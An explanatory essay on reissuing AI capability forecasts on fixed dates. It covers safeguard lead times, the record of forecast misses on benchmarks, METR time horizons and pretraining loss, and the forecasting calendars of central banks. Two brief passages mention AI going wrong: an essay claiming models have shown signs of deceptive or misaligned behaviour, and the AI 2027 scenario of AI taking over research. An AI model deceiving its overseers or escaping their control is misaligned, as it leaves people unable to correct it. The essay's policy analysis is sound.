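# Scheduled Forecast Revisions in AI Governance Commitments

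## What a scheduled forecast revision is and what it changes

A scheduled forecast revision is a forecast reissued on a date set in advance. Central banks reissue their inflation forecasts this way. In artificial intelligence (AI) governance, the forecasts that matter most concern how soon AI models will be able to do certain dangerous things, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and how long developers need to build protections against them. AI companies and lawmakers have based commitments on both estimates. These estimates can go out of date long before anyone is required to replace them.

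Suppose a company estimates in January that its models will reach one of these dangerous capabilities in 18 months. The safeguard takes nine months to build and test, so management plans to start work in month nine. The company publishes the estimate in its safety policy, and nobody is required to review it again.

In month four, surprising test results come in. A revised forecast would now place the capability in month 12, so work on the safeguard should have started in month three. How late the safeguard will be depends on when the company revises its forecast.

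| When the company redoes the estimate | Work starts | Safeguard ready | Months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Month 9 | Month 18 | 6 |
| On a fixed date in month 6 | Month 6 | Month 15 | 3 |
| As soon as the test results arrive | Month 4 | Month 13 | 1 |

If work starts in month S and takes L months, and the capability arrives in month T, the safeguard is late by S + L − T months whenever that number is positive. A fixed revision date can only bring S forward. In this example, that halves the delay. If the new estimate had been later, at month 15, starting in month 6 would have delivered the safeguard just in time, while the original plan would have delivered it three months late.

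The company can also hold the model back until the safeguard is ready. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the time between important capability changes reaching deployment with the time needed to assess and respond to them. It notes that protection may still be adequate when the first is shorter than the second, because developers can delay deployment. But delay costs money, and it only helps if the company knows in time that it should wait. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that must keep its risk under a ceiling and points out that a late pause cannot repair an earlier violation.

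If the estimate instead moved later, to month 30, the company could put off the safeguard until month 21 and assign its engineers to more urgent work.

A fixed revision date also changes what outsiders can infer. Without one, they can't tell whether the staff reviewed a forecast left unchanged for a year and still believed it, or never looked at it again. If the staff reissue the same number on the scheduled date, they are at least making a new statement that they have to defend.

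### Forecasts, thresholds and lead times

Here, a forecast is a statement about when something will happen or how large a quantity will be on a given date. The company's 18-month estimate is a *standing prediction*, meaning a forecast published once with no date set for revising it. A *reforecasting checkpoint* is a date fixed in advance on which a named body must reissue a forecast and explain what changed. The time between two checkpoints is the *review interval*. The *forecast revision* is the new forecast minus the old one for the same quantity, in this case 12 minus 18, or minus six months. An *off-cycle update* is a revision made before the scheduled date because a condition written down beforehand has been met. The last row of the table would be an off-cycle update if the company had named such test results in advance as a reason to reforecast.

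A single figure like "18 months" leaves out the range of dates the company considers plausible. If the figure is a median, the company thinks the capability is as likely to arrive before month 18 as after it. A safeguard that will be ready exactly in month 18 therefore has a 50% chance of being late, even if the forecast is sound. To have a 90% chance of being ready in time, the company would have to plan for a much earlier date, the one by which it sees only a 10% chance of the capability having arrived. A revision that widens the range but leaves the median unchanged can therefore require the company to start work earlier.

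The dangerous capability in the example is a *capability threshold*, a level of AI ability at which a company's policy or a law calls for stronger safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes this from a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, though a developer may use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. Capability thresholds appear mostly in *frontier safety frameworks*, the policies that companies publish for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced such a framework by November 2025.

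The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can choose to follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, has a similar concept called *systemic risk tiers*. These are measurable levels of risk, defined mainly by what a model can do. For each risk handled this way, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires companies to include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, so there is always a next tier to forecast.

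*Safeguard lead time* is the time needed to build and test a safeguard once work on it begins, nine months in the example. It is also a forecast, and can be as wrong as the other one. Lead times vary widely between safeguards. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) judges that defending AI software against the most capable cyberattackers would take years of concerted effort. An 18-month warning is too late for a safeguard like that, even if work starts immediately. Work has to begin while the threshold still looks remote, which is when forecasts are least certain.

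Under an *if-then commitment*, as Holden Karnofsky describes it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), protections Y must be in place if a model has capability X, and the developer delays deployment or development if they are not. The commitment doesn't specify a date, so people can agree to it even if they disagree about when, or whether, a model will have the capability.

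### Testing, forecasting, moving the line and reviewing the policy

People use "review" and "reassessment" for four different activities, so it is easy to mistake a promise to do one for a promise to do the others.

Testing shows what a model can do now. Suppose the invented company breaks its dangerous task into ten steps and finds in month four that its current model can complete six. Forecasting is about models that do not exist yet, as when the company expects that a successor will complete all ten steps in month 12. Revising a threshold means changing the level of capability that requires the safeguard, for instance by deciding that eight steps are already dangerous enough. A review of the whole policy covers how the company carries it out, such as whether staff ran the tests they had promised and whether the right people sign off on a release.

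Testing current models and forecasting progress overlap. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes "alert thresholds", set below the critical level to flag that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. Evidence about a current model triggers the alert, but where the threshold should be set depends on a forecast of how fast models will improve before that assessment, and the test results alone do not show this forecast. Google DeepMind may move the threshold or test more often if the rate of progress suggests that the gap between the two levels has become too small.

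Thresholds also become outdated. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written at the request of the state's governor, recommends that lawmakers allow for changes to a threshold's value and, where needed, to what it measures. A law that applies above a certain amount of computing power might need a higher cutoff, or one based on the number of users instead.

Changing a capability threshold also changes the date when a company expects to reach it. If the invented company decided that a model had the dangerous capability only when it could complete 12 steps, two of them new and harder, the expected date would slip by months even though the company's view of its own models stayed the same. A forecast revision therefore has to compare forecasts for the same threshold. A company that changes its threshold and its forecast on the same day should also publish the new forecast for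 the old threshold, because otherwise nobody can tell how much each change moved the date.

A document can set dates for one of the four activities and not the others. In December 2025, the evaluation group METR compared 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to test its systems every quarter, and sooner if performance rises sixfold, but sets no dates for the policy updates it promises. Amazon revisits its policy at least once a year but ties its tests to events, such as training runs and releases, rather than to a calendar. METR sorted the contents of the 12 policies into nine common elements, which include the frequency of tests and the updating of policies but not forecasting.

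The EU Code requires companies that sign it to forecast when they will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of their models has reached, and to state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the forecast. They run lighter tests at trigger points they choose. They assess the framework as a whole every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it inadequate, and attach a log of what changed and why to any update. A company that left its forecast unchanged would have no forecast change to log. The general duty to keep the framework's contents current covers the forecast, but the European Commission's rules on updating frameworks set no separate date for reissuing it.

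### The parts of a checkpoint

Setting a review date may not achieve much on its own. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for American regulators who routinely update old rules in light of new knowledge. They found 32 reported initiatives, mostly in environmental, health and safety regulation. Six were promises to review existing rules every two, three or five years, and they could not confirm that anyone had kept any of them. Only five of the 32 met their definition of planned adaptation, which requires a prior commitment to re-evaluate the rule from scratch and a systematic effort to collect new facts for the re-evaluation.

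For forecasts of AI capabilities, a working checkpoint has seven parts.

1. A quantity to forecast, defined tightly enough that two people would agree on whether it had come about. Without it, the company can revise its forecast by changing the subject.
2. A date. Without it, the old number stands until changing it suits somebody.
3. A responsible body, named in advance. Without one, the day passes and no particular person has failed to do anything.
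4. An early trigger for off-cycle updates. Without it, the news of month four waits until month six.
5. A consequence, meaning a duty that depends on the new forecast, such as starting work on the safeguard once the time remaining falls below the lead time plus a margin. Without it, the company learns that it is late and carries on as before.
6. An explanation of what changed. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether evidence moved the number or convenience did.
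7. A score, which compares earlier forecasts with what happened. Without it, forecasters can miss in the same direction year after year and nobody need notice.

The consequence is probably the easiest part to leave out, because a checkpoint can produce respectable reports without one. McCray and colleagues call this "learning without changing". In their example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration published a series of studies on how its past safety rules had worked out, but none of the agency staff they interviewed knew of a case in which it had used the studies to adjust the rules. They also found the opposite problem, "changing without learning", in which agencies altered or dropped rules without really trying to find out what those rules had done.

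In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a particular course of action would change that chance. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions about how the timeline would change under different policies. As examples of concrete early triggers, they say planners who assume a long timeline should reconsider if AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own, or if AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

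Scoring forecasts is simple, and it can show which kinds of forecast deserve more trust, which a standing prediction that nobody checks cannot do. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes how the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, registered its predictions for 2025 in advance and compared them with events before inviting a new round. The combined forecast of those who took part in 2025 was about right on benchmark scores, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. One year of results is limited evidence, but it suggests that the same people's benchmark forecasts deserve more trust than their forecasts of public opinion.

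### The question and the answers people give

Should AI commitments require their underlying forecasts to be revised on fixed dates, or let each forecast stand until someone chooses to change it?

Some proposals favour reviews at fixed intervals. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends reviewing governance arrangements at intervals such as every quarter or every six months, and requires each review to consider incidents, near misses and changes to the models. The paper addresses governance arrangements as a whole rather than forecasts in particular, but its reasoning that a single certification is not enough under this much uncertainty also applies to forecasts.

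Others put more weight on events than on schedules. Sarma and colleagues argue that if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s, annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions, and governments will need indicators they can follow in real time. Scheduled revisions and event-based triggers can coexist, so the disagreement is partly about which to rely on more.

Another response is to depend less on forecasts. Some people draw that lesson from if-then commitments, although the Carnegie Endowment primer gives the hypothetical example of a company planning its hiring around dangerous capabilities "in N years". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that because timelines may be very short, protections should be "anytime", meaning that a developer could put them in place quickly whenever they were needed. In the 18-month example, this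 would reduce L, so a bad forecast would do less damage. The approach is hardest to apply to safeguards that take years to put in place.

Some people think the problem is a lack of willingness to act when a condition is met, so even monthly forecast revisions would make little difference. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, asks what conditions for a pause someone might have written down in 2020, including signs of deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that AI models have since met or nearly met all of them while development continued. Another worry is that each scheduled revision gives a company a chance to relax its commitments. Reviews can lead to stricter or looser rules. McCray and colleagues found that when American regulators re-examined their air quality standards under a five-year schedule that they often missed, they tightened some standards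 and loosened others.

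## How quickly forecasts about AI have gone out of date

Many AI forecasts have now reached their target dates, and a good number were wrong by a wide margin. A scheduled revision might not have helped. The forecasters may have misread evidence they already had, and could misread it again at the next review. If the decisive evidence appeared after they published, a review would help only if it came after that evidence and early enough for someone to act. So it matters when the evidence appeared and who had it first, as well as how large the error was.

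### Mathematics

In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on MATH, a test of competition mathematics problems that his group had built. The best score at the time was 6.9%. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022 and a little over 50% by June 2025. The record in June 2022 was 50.3%, as Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in*, about the level they had expected three years later. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams running up to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. They somewhat overestimated progress on a third test, which measured whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately altered pictures.

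More frequent revision would not have corrected the MATH forecast for June 2022. The 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed, and until then the record was about 7%. Anyone reviewing the forecast in May would have seen almost no progress since the previous summer and might well have lowered it.

Knowing the 50.3% result helped forecasters predict later scores. Steinhardt made new forecasts in July 2022, after seeing the result, and the score a year later, 69.6%, fell close to the middle of the predicted range, according to Steinhardt's follow-up, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). A forecasting tournament held the same year allows a closer comparison, because its participants forecast around July and again around October. In the first round, the superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would pass 55% by 2024.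 It passed that level a year early. By the second round, three months later, they had learned of the 50.3% result and raised their forecasts substantially, which removed much of the error.

Forecasting again at a later date helped the Hypermind crowd less. Their second MMLU forecast closed in August 2022, a month after Steinhardt's, so they had more information. Their median was at one point 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two published methods would probably already give 74.2%. The true score was again far outside their range.

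The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, has since scored the first 38 of the 172 questions. The most striking miss in its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI questions, superforecasters gave what actually happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave it 24.6%. These misses are hard to put down to luck alone, although the four questions are not independent, since the same advances in language models raised the results on all of them. The participants did not underestimate progress in every technology. The median superforecaster expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

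Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly, which favours both rules. Still, a company that reissues a forecast every six months could publish a simple trend line next to it with almost no extra work, so that outsiders could see whether the staff's judgement improved on the trend.

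A much longer-range forecast went out of date within a year. In August and September 2025 the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize (*Wave 2*, 2025). The experts put the chance at 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to Bazir's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

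The forecast date for such a question can stay late because of how the question is worded. In mid-2026, the median forecast for *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, was December 2035, with only 17 people taking part. The question requires the AI to operate independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so a correct solution would not settle it immediately. A company that defined a capability threshold this strictly could truthfully report that its models were still below it long after they had begun to do what people were worried about.

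### Test scores and effects in the world

In 2025, 421 people answered a survey that the AI Futures Project helped to organise, which covered both kinds of question. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, wrote *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* with the survey's organisers. It compares the respondents' median forecasts with the results at the end of the year.

| Quantity | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
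|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
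| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Where the table gives two starting scores, OpenAI's o3 model raised the record while the survey was still new. The top FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 40.7%, and the median forecast was off by less than a percentage point, so a quantity can change fast without being hard to forecast. Scores can also get so close to the maximum that a benchmark has little left to measure. The best score on FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, rose from about 5% at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A company that ties its forecast to one named test may need a new test by the next checkpoint.

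Old data explains only a small part of the miss in the revenue forecast. The $4.7 billion starting figure included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, so fresher data would have closed at most about $3 billion of the $14 billion gap. The rest came from growth of almost five times in a year, which nobody could have predicted from the December figure. A review in June could have picked up much of that growth because revenue accumulates month by month, whereas the MATH record jumped without any such warning.

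*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Most expected that AI would not match the best of several teams of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached that level. An official who relied on these forecasts would therefore have expected at least five years before the risk rose fivefold, when the experts' condition for that rise was about to be met.

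A six-month review interval would have been short enough to catch this. Running the test on the newest model would have caught it sooner, because the experts were partly wrong about what AI could already do, and testing is a better way to find that out than forecasting.

Forecasters have also overestimated the effect of AI, as they did in a laboratory experiment with mid-2025 models. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had only internet access, and the other also had language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues' *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares the results with predictions that 77 forecasters made in advance. The median forecast was that 27% of the group with language models would complete all three core tasks,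 but only 5.2% did. For the internet-only group, the median forecast was 12% and the result was 6.6%. The difference between the two groups' actual completion rates was not statistically significant. Virologists made the largest errors, with a median forecast of 40% for the group with language models.

Three months later, Parry and colleagues showed the forecasters the results, and 65 of them answered again. On the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The answers also moved closer together, which may partly be because the forecasters had seen one another's numbers. A checkpoint should work roughly like this, with people restating their forecasts for the same event after seeing a new result, so that anyone can count how many changed and in which direction.

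Within about a year, experts' forecasts proved more than five years too late on a written virology test and about five times too high on what novices could do in a laboratory. A company that learned only from the first error would have shifted all its biological forecasts earlier, including those already too early. When a duty takes effect also depends on what triggers it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. A safeguard that a company must add when it can't rule out danger may be required well before novices succeed in a laboratory.

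Software work has a similar gap between scores and usefulness. METR found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified (METR, *Notes*). Findings about usefulness also go out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down, but newer data suggest that later models speed developers up materially.

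*AI 2027*, a scenario by members of the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research and capabilities surge, is the best-known forecast that its own authors later revised. Near the end of 2025, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he now expected a later date. The forum user sorenj, in *sorenj's Shortform*, agreed that the second half of 2025 had felt slower than the scenario, but found that progress on METR's measure of task length was still close to it. Another co-author, Eli Lifland, at one point had a median of around 2031 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), years after the date in the title. A forecaster can reasonably lengthen a timeline while a benchmark stays on schedule if the benchmark captures only part of what the timeline is about, but readers who see only a new date can't tell whether that is the reason.

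### Task length

Much of the argument about AI timelines now relies on METR's time horizons. METR measures how long human experts take to complete tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. It then estimates the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time for a stricter version. An agent with an 80% horizon of three hours should complete four out of five tasks that take an expert three hours.

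METR estimated early on that the horizon doubled about every seven months. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that four leading models of 2025, including o3 and GPT-5, were one to three months ahead of that trend. By early 2026 a LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, put growth at about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), up from roughly threefold before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months). The post also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn from feedback on their own attempts.

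The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes this growth during a survey of LEAP's panel. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. More than four fifths of the growth that the median expert expected by December had occurred in under three weeks.

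The same experts expected an 8-hour horizon by 2030, and superforecasters expected it by 2028. Starting from the Mythos result, the horizon would reach 8 hours in about five months at the faster growth rate and about ten months at the slower one, well before the end of 2027 in both cases. The experts may have had reasons for a later date, since one strong model can sit above the trend and growth could slow. They would have had to explain those reasons at a checkpoint that compared their forecast with the trend line.

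METR also revises its measurements. In January 2026 it enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks that take at least eight hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lowered the upper end of the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. In March METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

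If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a 20% cut delays the estimated date at which models reach any given length by a little over a month. A range whose upper end is 2.3 times the estimate means models could be more than four months further along than the central figure suggests. The correction was therefore small next to the remaining uncertainty, though a company with a safeguard nearly due would want to know about both. Corrections like these don't mean that AI got better or worse, and a forecast revision that follows one should be labelled as a change in measurement. METR's measurement tools may also be nearing their limits. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow.

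### What repeated surveys can measure

LEAP, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), is the closest thing AI has to a regular schedule of forecasts. It surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public every month. But the organisers ask about different subjects each month, so a forecast can go much longer without an update. For example, they waited nine months to repeat a question first asked in the summer of 2025, about how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9.

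Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants moved by no more than one level. These modest shifts are reasonable for a question about 2040, but would be worrying if the question were about next year.

Researchers can tell whether people have changed their minds by asking them the same question twice, but most surveys don't allow this comparison. Katja Grace surveyed AI researchers in 2016 and repeated the survey in 2022 with the same questions, wording and rule for choosing whom to ask. Only 45 of the 740 people who answered in 2022 had also answered in 2016, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. If the median date changes between two such surveys, part of the change may come from having asked different people.

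The Forecasting Research Institute has also had to correct its description of a forecast. Its first LEAP report presented one figure as the probability that experts gave to "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that someone who expects "rapid" to get 30% of the vote need not think rapid progress has a 30% chance. A reader's comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* acknowledges that the institute revised the text. Without the correction, anyone scoring the forecast in 2030 would have compared it with the wrong outcome.

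### The break in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to 2022, all measured on the same sample of its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen, before it is trained to follow instructions. The figures seem to justify a large revision, though it isn't clear what should be revised.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Someone who had extended the old line in January would have expected all of 2026 to bring as much improvement as OpenAI's models made in under two months.

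Whether a company that saw this should bring forward its forecasts of dangerous capabilities depends on why the line is steep. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that the first explanation to rule out is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the company was catching up, and extending the line into 2027 would overestimate progress. If AI is itself speeding up the research, the steep line could continue. Ten months of data from one company are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

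Loss also misses much of what makes models capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply and noted that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The reverse happened in 2026, when loss broke its trend but two broad indexes of capability did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which could explain the mismatch.

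A sensible revision in December 2026 would probably widen the range of dates, start it earlier, and move the median closer to the date the capability indexes suggest. For safeguards that have to be ready in time with 90% confidence, the deadline depends on the early end of that range.

### How soon anyone could have known

Changes in the pace of AI progress take time to detect. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in its index of model capabilities nearly doubled in April 2024, using scores that include a model released in November 2025. Two years after the change, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several curves predicted data held back from the fitting and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. A careful forecaster reviewing the data in the summer of 2024 would most likely have extended the older,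 slower trend.

Even so, that review would have been useful, because it would have started from the current level. Frequent resets of this kind limit the error even if the assumed growth rate stays wrong. Suppose a forecaster expects horizons to triple each year when they are really growing tenfold. After 12 months without a revision, the true horizon is 3.3 times the forecast. If the forecaster resets the starting point every six months but keeps the same growth rate, the gap never exceeds about 1.8 times. With a reset every three months, it never exceeds about 1.35 times.

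The arithmetic assumes steady growth, so it offers little protection against a jump like the one on MATH. A review in any earlier month would have missed that jump, and the forecast needed an off-cycle update on the day the result came out. The arithmetic also assumes the forecaster can see the current level. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in February 2026, but the company did not release the figures until November. For those nine months, only people inside OpenAI could have measured the change and revised the forecast.

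## How central banks revise forecasts on a published calendar

Central banks publish their economic forecasts on dates announced in advance, whereas OpenAI chose when to publish its pretraining loss. The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) and the Bank of England each publish forecasts four times a year.

Central banks need forecasts because interest rate changes take time to affect inflation, much as AI companies need them because safeguards take time to prepare. The Bank of England aims for 2% inflation and raises interest rates when it expects prices to rise too fast. Its November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) collects studies of how long a rate change takes to have its greatest effect on inflation, with estimates ranging from about nine months to four years.

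### A round at the Fed

The Federal Reserve publishes its forecasts, the *Summary of Economic Projections*, after every second meeting of its rate-setting committee, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC). It released the June set at 2 p.m. on the last day of a two-day meeting (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Each policymaker submits his or her own forecasts for economic growth, unemployment and inflation, covering the current year, the next two years and the longer run. Every September they add another year, according to *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, September 2025* (2025), on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog. They use the information available at the time of the meeting. Each participant also assumes the monetary policy that he or she considers appropriate, according to the Fed's explanatory text in Metals Mine's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections* (2026).

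A policymaker who assumes good policy will usually assume that inflation returns to target. The median inflation forecast for 2028 was 2.0% in December 2025, March 2026 and June 2026, although the forecast for 2026 rose by more than a percentage point over the same period. The longer-range inflation forecasts therefore reveal little about how worried policymakers are. Their interest rate forecasts are more informative because they show how much tightening each policymaker thinks the target will require.

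Those forecasts appear in the "dot plot", a chart with one anonymous dot per participant for each year. In June 2026, one participant expected a rate cut by the end of the year, eight expected no change and nine expected at least one rise, according to investingLive (2026). The median was 3.8% after rounding, halfway between the ninth and tenth of the 18 dots, which were at 3.625% (no change) and 3.875% (one rise). This headline figure matched nobody's forecast and did not show that participants were evenly split over whether rates would rise. The dots show how much participants disagree, but not how unsure each one is, and participants who agree closely could still all be wrong.

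Kevin Warsh, chairing the committee for the first time, did not submit a dot, leaving 18 instead of the usual 19 (Saphir, 2026, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*). A 19th dot at either of the two middle values, 3.6% and 3.9%, would have made that value the median. According to Saphir, Warsh encouraged colleagues to keep submitting their dots but described the projections as "the practice of this committee", which would be easier to drop than a duty.

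Warsh has also set up task forces to review how the Fed works, whose members range from academics to chief executives (Halaschak, 2026, *Academics and CEOs dominate Fed advisory boards*). In June he expected most of the task forces to finish by the end of the year (Fed Agenda, 2026, *Weekly Update*). The Fed still published projections in September, but it may stop publishing them. Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed's forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, argues that the Fed has forecast badly for some time and that the dot plot is probably more trouble than it is worth.

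A poor forecasting record is a weak reason to stop publishing forecasts, since nobody would know about the record if the Fed had not published them. A better argument for stopping is that publishing a forecast makes it harder to change one's mind. Mahedy (2026), in *Way Too Early Takes on the October FOMC Meeting*, criticises how Warsh has managed the changes but agrees that published forecasts had begun to constrain policymakers. An AI company could have the same trouble if its staff had to publicly defend the date they forecast last quarter every time they changed it.

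The committee also meets between forecasting rounds. Warsh (2026) recalled in *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* that members agreed in July 2026 that inflation was too high, but most preferred to wait for more data. In September they raised rates by a quarter of a point. Half of the dots published in June had shown no rise by year-end.

### A round at the Bank of England

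The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) meets eight times a year, according to the Jersey Evening Post, and publishes forecasts at four of those meetings. Staff prepare a single forecast for the whole committee. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) describes how they do it. In November 2026 the round had roughly these steps:

1. Staff set the assumptions. They averaged market prices for oil, gas and future interest rates over the 15 working days to 27 October, and added the measures in the government's Budget of 28 October.
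2. They estimated the current state of the economy. Official figures arrive late, so statistical models fill in the most recent quarter and the current one. For inflation, the models also cover the next quarter.
3. They projected the following three years using COMPASS, the Bank's main model of the economy, along with more specialised models and their own judgement.
4. A majority of the MPC agreed that the result was a reasonable baseline. The committee also considered two scenarios, one with higher energy prices and one with weaker demand.
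5. The MPC voted on 4 November, by eight to one, to raise its interest rate, known as Bank Rate, by a quarter of a point to 4%. The ninth member wanted a larger rise.

The time between fixing the assumptions and publishing is short. In April the Bank stopped collecting market prices on the 22nd, finished its meeting on the 29th and published on the 30th.

The Bank's staff assume the interest rates that financial markets expect, whereas each Fed policymaker assumes the rates they would choose themselves. The Bank's forecast therefore shows what would happen if the markets were right about policy, which may not be what the committee expects. In November the markets expected Bank Rate to reach 4.9%, and on that path inflation was forecast to fall to 1.8% by the end of 2029. A reader could reasonably infer that rates might not need to rise that far to meet the inflation target.

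The Bank shows uncertainty with fan charts, bands of colour that widen around the central forecast. It sets their width from its own forecast errors since 2004, excluding those from the pandemic, and expects the outcome to fall inside the fan 90 times out of 100. Excluding the pandemic is defensible, but the 90% then applies only if nothing comparable happens. An AI company would also have to decide whether to count sudden jumps, such as the one on the MATH benchmark in 2022. If it excluded them, its range of dates would be too narrow when another jump happened, which is when the range matters most.

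### Revisions that keep going the same way

The Fed's forecasts of US inflation in 2026 show the uses and limits of a published calendar. The December and March medians come from Newsquawk's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections*, and the June medians come from Fed Agenda.

| Date of forecast | Inflation in 2026 | Inflation in 2027 | Inflation in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
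| March 2026 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| June 2026 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 2.0% |

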